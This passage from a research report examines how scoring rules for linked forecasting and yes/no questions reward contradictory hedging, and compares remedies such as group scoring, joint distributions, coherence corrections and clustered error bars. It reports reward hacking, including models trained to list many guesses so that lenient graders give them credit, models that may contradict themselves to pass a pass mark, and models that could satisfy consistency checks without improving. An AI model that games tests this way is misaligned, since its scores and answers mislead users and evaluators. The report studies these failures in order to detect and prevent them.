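with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.8. The replies became much shorter, but the model still listed several candidates. The formula helps to explain why. A reply can be eight times as long as the correct answer before it loses anything, so if the answer is one word, the model can list eight one-word guesses for free. The problem went away when another language model judged whether the whole reply agreed with the correct answer.

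*LongTraceRL* (2026) found that partial credit can have the same effect. When wrong answers could still earn credit on a separate checklist, training pushed the model towards listing names from the text that looked like possible answers. This model earned a higher total reward than one that got checklist credit only for right answers, but its average benchmark score was lower (57.1 compared with 59.0).

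These models didn't need to know the scoring rule, because training made the better-rewarded replies more common. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why some models guess an answer to a science problem and then check it instead of deriving it. If training rewards only the final answer, guessing always beats giving up. The paper presents this as a conjecture and proposes a controlled training experiment to test it.

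An evaluator could test whether a trained model lists answers out of fixed habit by telling it that a stricter grader will mark its replies. If it keeps listing answers, it is not responding to the stated score. Turtel and colleagues trained one model with five strictly proper scores and found that even rewards with the same ideal answer can leave different habits.

### Forecasting bots that compete for prizes

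Prize tournaments for forecasting bots include linked questions and give entrants a reason to exploit the links. In 2024, Metaculus ran a three-month tournament with $30,000 in prizes and more than 300 yes-or-no questions. The organisers asked several questions about some quantities, such as whether American GDP growth would exceed 2% and whether it would exceed 4%. In their analysis, they treated about 60% of the questions as related to others and gave them less weight.

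Links between questions affected the ranking even without any sign of strategy. One simple bot run by Metaculus rose from 13th on the ordinary leaderboard to 6th after the reweighting, largely because it had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. An evaluator who saw only the ranking couldn't tell a deliberate bet from bad luck on one topic.

Surveys of the people who build these bots give little sign of shared-cause betting. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best spring 2026 survey* compared 33 features of bots with their average scores, and none of those features concerned links between questions. Bots whose code pushed forecasts towards 0% or 100% tended to do worse (correlation −0.30), but none of the 33 relationships was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The average score would also be a poor measure of a bet that aims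 only at first place.

Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* collects lessons from 37 bot builders. One tried exaggerating forecasts and hedging them, but dropped both because they seemed to do more harm than good. Another came 20th in the autumn with a simple bot and about 63rd in the spring, after adding exaggeration and several other features.

None of them describes betting on a shared cause to win. The closest example is a builder who told the bot to assume that 2026 would be "more chaotic than the previous 2 decades". That assumption could move many forecasts in the same direction, making them do well or badly together. The builder seems to have meant it as an honest judgement about the year, but someone making a deliberate bet could have written the same prompt.

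Another builder let the bot read its past output and correct it to form a consistent view, and credited this with a late rise in the ranking. A bot would also need to see its other answers to hedge across them, although this builder's aim was consistency. The replies are weak evidence that nobody hedges, because the builders chose what to mention and had little reason to reveal a trick that worked.

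### Whether the score or the system is at fault

One view is that evaluators shouldn't fault a model for contradicting itself if their scoring rewards contradiction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar point about guessing. If a test gives marks only for right answers, saying "I don't know" never has the best expected score. Of the evaluations the paper examined from popular leaderboards, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. By the same reasoning, a 50% pass mark on contradictory pairs makes contradiction the surest way to pass.

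Paleka and colleagues add that exploiting a benchmark's weaknesses can be a side effect of trying to improve the score and need not be adversarial. This fits the search models that listed several answers. Their developers chose the reward, and changing it largely solved the problem.

The opposing view is that a model should answer the question it is asked, whatever the marking scheme rewards. Someone who asks whether A will win wants to know about A. If a model changes its answer because of a pass mark, the user can't rely on it, and Højmark and colleagues' o3 results show that a model facing such a conflict can also break promises.

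An evaluator can tell whether a model is gaming the test or following instructions by repeating the experiment with different prompts. Some prompts should ask for the most accurate and consistent answers, and others should ask the model to maximize its chance of passing. If the model contradicts itself only when asked to maximize its chance of passing, it is doing what the evaluator asked. If it contradicts itself under the 50% pass mark despite a clear request for consistency, it is gaming the test. The pass rate overstates the model's knowledge in both cases, so the evaluator needs a better score either way, but ignoring the request for consistency is also a reason to distrust the model's answers elsewhere.

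## Choosing a scoring scheme for linked questions

An evaluator can handle linked questions by marking them as a group, asking for one answer that covers the whole group, correcting contradictory answers before scoring them, or subtracting marks for contradictions. Each remedy removes at least some of the reward for inconsistent hedging. But their drawbacks differ, and most do little to discourage shared-cause betting.

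The table compares four ways of marking right-or-wrong answers, using the race between A (60%) and B and the three-candidate race with chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. "Backing the favourite" means answering "yes" for the favourite and "no" for everyone else. The figures are average shares of the available marks.

| Marking | Two candidates: backing the favourite | Two candidates: "yes" to both | Three candidates: backing the favourite | Three candidates: "no" to all |
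|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mark per question | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| A mark per question, minus one mark per contradictory group | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Share of right answers, squared | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

### Marking the whole group

All-or-nothing group credit is the strictest of these schemes. A group of contradictory answers always scores zero because at least one of them must be wrong.

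All-or-nothing credit also changes which answers are best. In the three-candidate race, a system now does best by answering "yes" for the 40% candidate, even though it believes this answer is probably wrong. It gets no credit for expressing doubt, and a forecaster who is 60% sure of A gives the same answers as one who is 99% sure. The scheme therefore suits questions with a knowable answer much better than forecasts.

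Requiring every answer in a group to be correct also penalizes single mistakes heavily. A system that gets 95% of questions right, with independent mistakes, gets only 77% of five-question groups completely right. The result also depends strongly on group size. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) increased the groups in a reading test from three questions to six. Qwen3-32B's share of completely correct groups fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy per question fell only from 70% to 64%.

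Researchers have used all-or-nothing scoring for years to catch models that rely on shortcuts. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed testing a model on a set of very similar examples and counting it as consistent only if it gets all of them right. Winoground (2022) used a similar method with two images and two captions. *NaturalBench* (2024) extended the idea to questions about images, giving a point only when a model answers all four image-question pairs in a group correctly. Then-recent models such as Qwen2-VL and Molmo scored 55% to 70% behind humans on it.

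For example, *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for models that make routine decisions inside larger AI systems. Of its 40,033 questions, 7,800 come in groups, and in most groups the questions differ by one decisive detail. In one pair, the price of an item plus shipping must be below 500.84 Swedish kronor. The total is 500.83 in one version and 500.85 in the other, so the right answers are "yes" and "no". A model that answers "yes" both times gets 50% of the questions right but no group credit, like a system that answers "yes" to both candidates. One model, Perplexity Decider, gave "yes" a probability of 86% in the first version and 84% in the second.

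Of the 40 decision models tested, 19 got fewer groups right than the 16.1% expected from random guessing. Some of them couldn't process the full input, but a model can also score below chance by giving the same answer to both versions of a question. A model that always does this never gets a yes-or-no pair right, whereas random guessing would get a quarter of them right.

All-or-nothing credit also discards partial knowledge. Across 2,400 yes-or-no pairs, Perplexity Decider gave the higher probability of "yes" to the right version 92.3% of the time, but answered both versions correctly only 74.1% of the time. Often its two probabilities were in the right order but on the same side of 50%. Replacing 50% with the best single cut-off for these pairs raised the share with both answers correct only to 74.2%.

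### How much of the drop comes from contradictions

A group score is nearly always lower than the average score, and the gap can look like evidence of inconsistency. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) argues that evaluators should compare a group score with the scores that are possible at the same accuracy. A system that gets 70% of questions right can get both questions right in anywhere from 40% to 70% of pairs, and would do so in 49% if its mistakes were independent.

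The next table makes this comparison for three benchmarks: *DecisionPivot*, QuALITY and *Video-MME-v2* (2026). QuALITY is the reading test that Eltahir and colleagues used, with five questions per group. *Video-MME-v2* has four questions about each of 800 videos and uses more lenient scoring. In some of its groups, the score is the squared share of right answers. In others, the questions follow the steps of an argument, and only the answers before the first mistake count.

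| Benchmark | System | Average score | Group score | Group score if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecisionPivot | SL-27B AutoThink | 94.0% | 86.9% | 86% |
| DecisionPivot | Perplexity Decider | 83.4% | 70.1% | 64% |
| DecisionPivot | JEV-27B | 70.3% | 44.2% | 43% |
| DecisionPivot | Clef 27B | 60.0% | 24.9% | 30% |
| QuALITY | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 78.7% | 79% |
| Video-MME-v2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 49.4% | 49% |
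| Video-MME-v2 | Human experts | 94.9% | 90.7% | 91% |

The last column is approximate. For DecisionPivot, it is calculated as if a model were equally accurate on every kind of task. For Video-MME-v2, the squared rule is applied to every group.

Most of the drops are about what independent mistakes would produce. *Video-MME-v2* treats the ratio of group score to average score as a sign of robustness, but under the squared rule, independent mistakes at accuracy *p* give a ratio of *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. For GPT-5, which gets 55.6% of the questions right, this predicts 66.7%, and the reported ratio is 66.5%, so the ratio adds very little information beyond the accuracy. The exception in the table is Clef 27B, whose group score is clearly lower than independent mistakes would explain. This fits a model that often gives both versions the same answer.

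#### Softer group marks

Squaring the share of right answers reduces the penalty for a slip, but doesn't always make contradiction unprofitable. With *k* options, backing the favourite has the higher average score only if the favourite's chance is above

(2*k* − 3)/(4*k* − 4).

With three options, backing the favourite scores better on average than answering "no" to every question only if the favourite has more than a 37.5% chance, so the 40% candidate is just above the threshold. With ten options, the threshold is 47%. If a prediction market divides a quantity into ten ranges and the likeliest has a 30% chance, answering "no" to all ten scores 0.81, while backing the favourite averages 0.75.

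Counting only the answers before the first mistake works better here. If a system has correctly answered "no" for every option but the last, the last one must be the winner, so a final "no" can't earn a point. But the score then depends on the order of the questions, and no answer after an early mistake counts.

The choice of scoring scheme may not matter much for ranking models. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about aerial video, scores a selection of models by the plain share of right answers, the squared share and all-or-nothing credit, and finds broadly the same order under all three. That result concerns models that answer normally, so a system built to exploit one of the rules could still move up the ranking.

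### Asking for one answer to the whole set

The evaluator can prevent contradictory answers by asking for a single distribution over all the outcomes. For the two candidates, it asks only for A's probability and gives B the rest. For three candidates, the system divides 100% among them, so it can't answer "no" to all three, and the evaluator applies the Brier or log score to the whole distribution.

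For right-or-wrong questions, the equivalent is to ask who will win. Eltahir and colleagues do something similar on a larger scale by combining the answer options for several questions into one list. The model must assign a different option to each question. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 68.3% of the QuALITY groups correctly in this format, compared with 78.7% when it answered each question separately.

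The drop under the joint format seems to come from the extra plausible options rather than from having to answer several questions at once. When the researchers kept the format but replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups, all eleven text models did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice.

A joint answer requires a complete list of outcomes. If a fourth candidate enters the race late, a forecast for three candidates can't be right, so the list needs an option for "someone else". The list can also become very long. An election and 20 policies that each pass or fail have more than two million combinations.

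Conditional questions reduce the number of probabilities needed when a common cause links the questions. If the 20 policies are independent once the winner is known, the evaluator needs only 41 probabilities: A's chance of winning, and each policy's chance under A and under B. The log score for the whole set is then the election's log score plus the log scores of the 20 policy forecasts made for the actual winner.

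This format greatly reduces the gain from a shared-cause bet. Suppose again that each policy has a 90% chance if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. If A wins, a forecaster who answered each policy question separately as if A were certain beats an honest one by about 5.0 in total log score. With the conditional format, a forecaster who gives A 99% instead of 60% gains only ln(0.99/0.60), or 0.5, because the election counts once no matter how many policies depend on it. If B wins, the bet lowers the total score by about 25 in the separate format and 3.7 in the conditional one.

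However, joint questions don't measure how consistent a system is in ordinary use, and Andrews and Sarkar don't expect most users to ask for forecasts as joint questions.

### Correcting the answers before scoring

If the questions have to stay separate, the evaluator can replace contradictory forecasts with the nearest coherent ones and score those. Forecasts of 60% for both candidates become 50% each, and forecasts of 0% for all three candidates become one third each. This improves the total Brier score whoever wins, by de Finetti's theorem.

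The correction hides the original fault. A system that said 60% for both candidates gets the same score as one that correctly reported an even race. In a three-way race, a system that gave every candidate no chance looks like one that honestly reported having no idea. Users who ask the first system a single question will still get the uncorrected answer, so the evaluator should publish the original score as well.

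It also depends on the evaluator identifying the links correctly. Suppose A has a 50% chance, B has 40%, and the evaluator has overlooked a third candidate with 10%. Forcing an honest forecaster's 50% and 40% to add up to 100% changes them to 55% and 45%, which raises the expected penalty from 0.490 to 0.495.

The guarantee covers the Brier score but not the number of right answers. Dragonevskiy corrected a small model's probabilities in this way for 206 groups of linked statements. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for statements and their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of paraphrases. Two paraphrases of a statement are either both true or both false, so averaging their probabilities can move a right answer to the wrong side of 50% as well as correct a wrong one. The samples are small, and the fall may amount to only a few answers.

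### Subtracting marks for contradictions

A penalty lowers the score for contradictory answers without changing the answers. With right-or-wrong marking, subtracting one mark for each contradictory group is always enough to stop contradictions from raising the average. Without the penalty, answering "no" to every option beats backing the favourite by 1 − 2*p* marks on average, where *p* is the favourite's chance, and this is always less than one. For pairs like A and B, the penalty has the same effect as all-or-nothing credit, because a contradictory pair earns one mark and the penalty removes it.

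When systems report probabilities, a strictly proper score already penalizes contradictions. Adding a separate penalty for them doesn't change the best report, since coherent honest forecasts never incur it. But the evaluator has to choose its weight, and a heavy penalty can favour the wrong system. For example, the penalty could be a weight times the squared gap between the two forecasts' total and 100%. A system that gives both candidates 60% has a Brier score of 0.52 (lower is better) and a squared gap of 0.04. A system that gives A 100% and B 0% has an average Brier score of 0.80 and no gap. If the weight is above 7, the second system scores better overall, although its forecasts are much worse.

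For this reason, Andrews recommends using measures of coherence alongside other evaluations. Reporting accuracy and arbitrage profit separately is simpler, unless the evaluator needs a single number. Readers can then see whether a low profit comes from good forecasts or from expressing certainty on every question.

### Weights and error bars

Even when nobody is hedging, linked questions contain less information than the same number of independent ones. The usual correction is the design effect,

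1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two questions in the same group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 100 questions provide as much information as about 33 independent ones. An evaluator who ignores this makes the error bars too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

The evaluator doesn't need to know ρ in advance. A clustered standard error first adds up the deviations from the average score within each group, then squares and adds the group totals:

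√(Σ over groups of (sum of the group's deviations)²) / number of questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed how to apply such methods to language-model tests. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for the calculation, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. If they are three times as large, the test provides only as much information as one with a ninth as many questions, all independent.

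Inconsistent hedging has the opposite effect. If a system answers "yes" to both candidates in 20 elections, it gets exactly one answer right in each pair. The deviations from its mean score cancel within each pair, so the clustered standard error is zero, while the ordinary formula gives 0.08. A clustered error bar much smaller than the ordinary one is a warning sign of this kind of hedging, and evaluators can check for it without adding questions.

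When comparing two systems, the evaluator should subtract their scores on each question and then cluster the differences. Another option is to resample whole groups, as Zhuang and colleagues do. Neither method helps if every question depends on the same election, because there is then only one group, and the evaluator can't tell from one group how much results would vary from election to election.

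#### How Metaculus weights related questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus gave related questions less weight when it compared bots with professional forecasters in 2024. An unrelated question has a weight of 1, and each question in a logically related group of *N* has a weight of

log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1).

The organisers chose the formula because its results seemed reasonable, and they acknowledged that people could disagree about the weights. The table's last column shows the correlation at which the design effect would give the same total.

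| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 |

The formula treats two related questions as near-duplicates but assumes much weaker links in large groups. This assumption suits 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship, since most teams' results are only weakly related. It is less suitable for 64 questions that all depend on one election. With a constant correlation of 0.5, no group, however large, could be worth more than two independent questions.

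Metaculus treats repeated questions separately, giving the first a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. Later copies should count less partly because bots can sometimes see other forecasters' earlier answers.

The weights changed the ranking considerably. One bot fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had answered more than 100 questions. The organisers saw this as a sign of how much luck remained in the unweighted ranking. They also calculated error bars using the total weight in place of the number of questions, which makes the bars wider.

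Weighting limits how much one topic can affect the total, so it reduces the gain from a shared-cause bet. It doesn't stop inconsistent hedging, because all the questions in a group have the same weight. Answering "No" for all three candidates still earns two thirds of the group's points. The evaluator should fix the weights before seeing any results, as Metaculus planned to do for its next tournament. Otherwise it is easy to find weights that favour a particular system.

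### Building systems to be more consistent

Developers can also try to remove contradictions from the system itself. Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that adjusts another model's forecasts in three steps:

1. It generates questions linked to the original, such as its negation.
2. It asks the model for a forecast on each one.
3. It finds the coherent forecasts that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model, and returns the one for the original question.

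The program's output can still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program changes the first answer to about 55% and the second to about 65%, so they still disagree. Applying the program to its own output reduces the gap further, but each round that uses negations doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds require 16 forecasts.

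In tests with GPT-4o mini, the program reduced contradictions on the checks it used, most on Negation and least on ExpEvidence. Using Negation and Paraphrase together reduced contradictions on both. But the program did not reliably improve results on other checks or accuracy, and four rounds on Negation worsened the Brier score.

This is consistent with de Finetti's theorem, which guarantees a better total only over all the linked questions. If a model gives both candidates a 60% chance and A wins, changing both forecasts to 50% raises the Brier penalty for A from 0.16 to 0.25 and lowers the penalty for B from 0.36 to 0.25. The total penalty falls from 0.52 to 0.50, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the original question, which may be the one that got worse.

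Training can go further, because it changes the model's answers to questions it hasn't seen. When Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on facts, the penalty for contradictions worked much more reliably when combined with a Brier penalty on statements whose truth value was known.

The table shows the effect of each penalty separately. It gives arbitrage profit per unit staked, as a median for negations and a mean for the same statement in two question formats.

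| Training | Negations | Same statement, two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and contradiction penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Rewarding accuracy alone therefore did not make the model more consistent across formats. The full training also reduced contradictions it had not targeted, in chains of comparisons (if X is larger than Y and Y is larger than Z, then X is larger than Z). This result is better than ArbitrageForecaster's, but it comes from a very small model tested on simple factual statements.

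Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks used in training without forecasting any better. They suggest choosing checks at random for each question, or having an adversary write checks that the model is likely to fail. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version of the second idea by training a small program to choose bets against the model. Half the available bets relied on nonexistent links between questions. The program learned to put about 75% of its stakes on the real links, and the model it helped train was about as consistent as one trained against the best possible bettor. Evaluators of such a model should keep some types of check out of training.

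### Rewarding sets of answers

Several proposals from 2026 would reward a model for a group of answers instead of for each one separately. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using arbitrage profit across a set of linked forecasts as a training signal. A computer can calculate this profit exactly without knowing the outcomes, and training on it might teach a model to consider related events even when asked about only one. The developer would still need to reward accuracy.

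*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) also argues for training on consistency. Dragonevskiy points out that rewards of this kind encourage agreement between repeated answers, not coherent probabilities across related statements. A model that always says "yes" to A and "yes" to B gives perfectly consistent answers to each question, even if the two answers contradict each other.

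Other rewards encourage variety. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give several different answers to one question and rewarded it for the number of correct answers. If only one answer can be right, the model earns the full reward whenever its list includes that answer. In the two-candidate race, a model that has to list two possible winners would earn full marks by naming both, even if it knew nothing about the election.

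On a test of medical diagnosis, where several diagnoses could be correct, this training increased the average number of correct diagnoses in a set of three from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of a single answer fell from 50% to 42%. Asking for three answers may explain part of the drop, because a normally trained model also scored 42% on its first answer when asked for three. On programming tasks, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 29% to 49%, so training for variety doesn't always make a model's best answer less accurate.

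Puri and colleagues also trained a version that gives a confidence for each answer. The average squared error of those confidences is subtracted from its score, and when only one answer can be right, the confidences must total no more than 100%. In the example with two candidates, naming both still earns 1, but the model loses 0.24 on average if it reports its actual confidences of 60% and 40%, and 0.25 if it reports 50% for each. Once the model names both, its score depends only on the confidences it reports, so listing both candidates no longer hides its confidence in each.

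Rewarding a model for varied answers could plausibly teach it to hedge across linked questions. Such rewards already teach it to spread its guesses within one answer, and when they ignore the model's stated confidence, they resemble the lenient rewards that led search models to list every candidate. These experiments reward several answers to one question, so it is unknown whether the model would also hedge across separate questions about A and B. A developer could test this by giving the model linked and unlinked pairs of questions under different pass marks, before and after the training. Until then, rewarding the probabilities as well as the answers is safer.

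### Matching the scheme to the purpose

No single scheme suits every evaluation, and several work best when combined. A contest that picks a winner needs separate precautions, such as a lottery or tests over several periods.

| Purpose | Suitable scheme | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing forecasters' accuracy | A strictly proper score on the original forecasts, with fixed weights and clustered error bars | One shared cause can decide the ranking |
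| Testing whether a system notices a decisive detail | All-or-nothing credit, reported with the average score | Ordinary slips can look like contradictions |
| Getting forecasts for a decision | One distribution over all outcomes, or conditional questions | An outcome may be missing from the list |
| Measuring consistency across separate conversations | Arbitrage profit, reported with accuracy | Near-certain answers can look coherent |
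| Using contradictory forecasts that already exist | The nearest coherent set, reported with the original score | A wrongly identified link makes good forecasts worse |
| Training a forecaster | A strictly proper score plus a penalty for contradictions, tested on unseen checks | The model may become overconfident |
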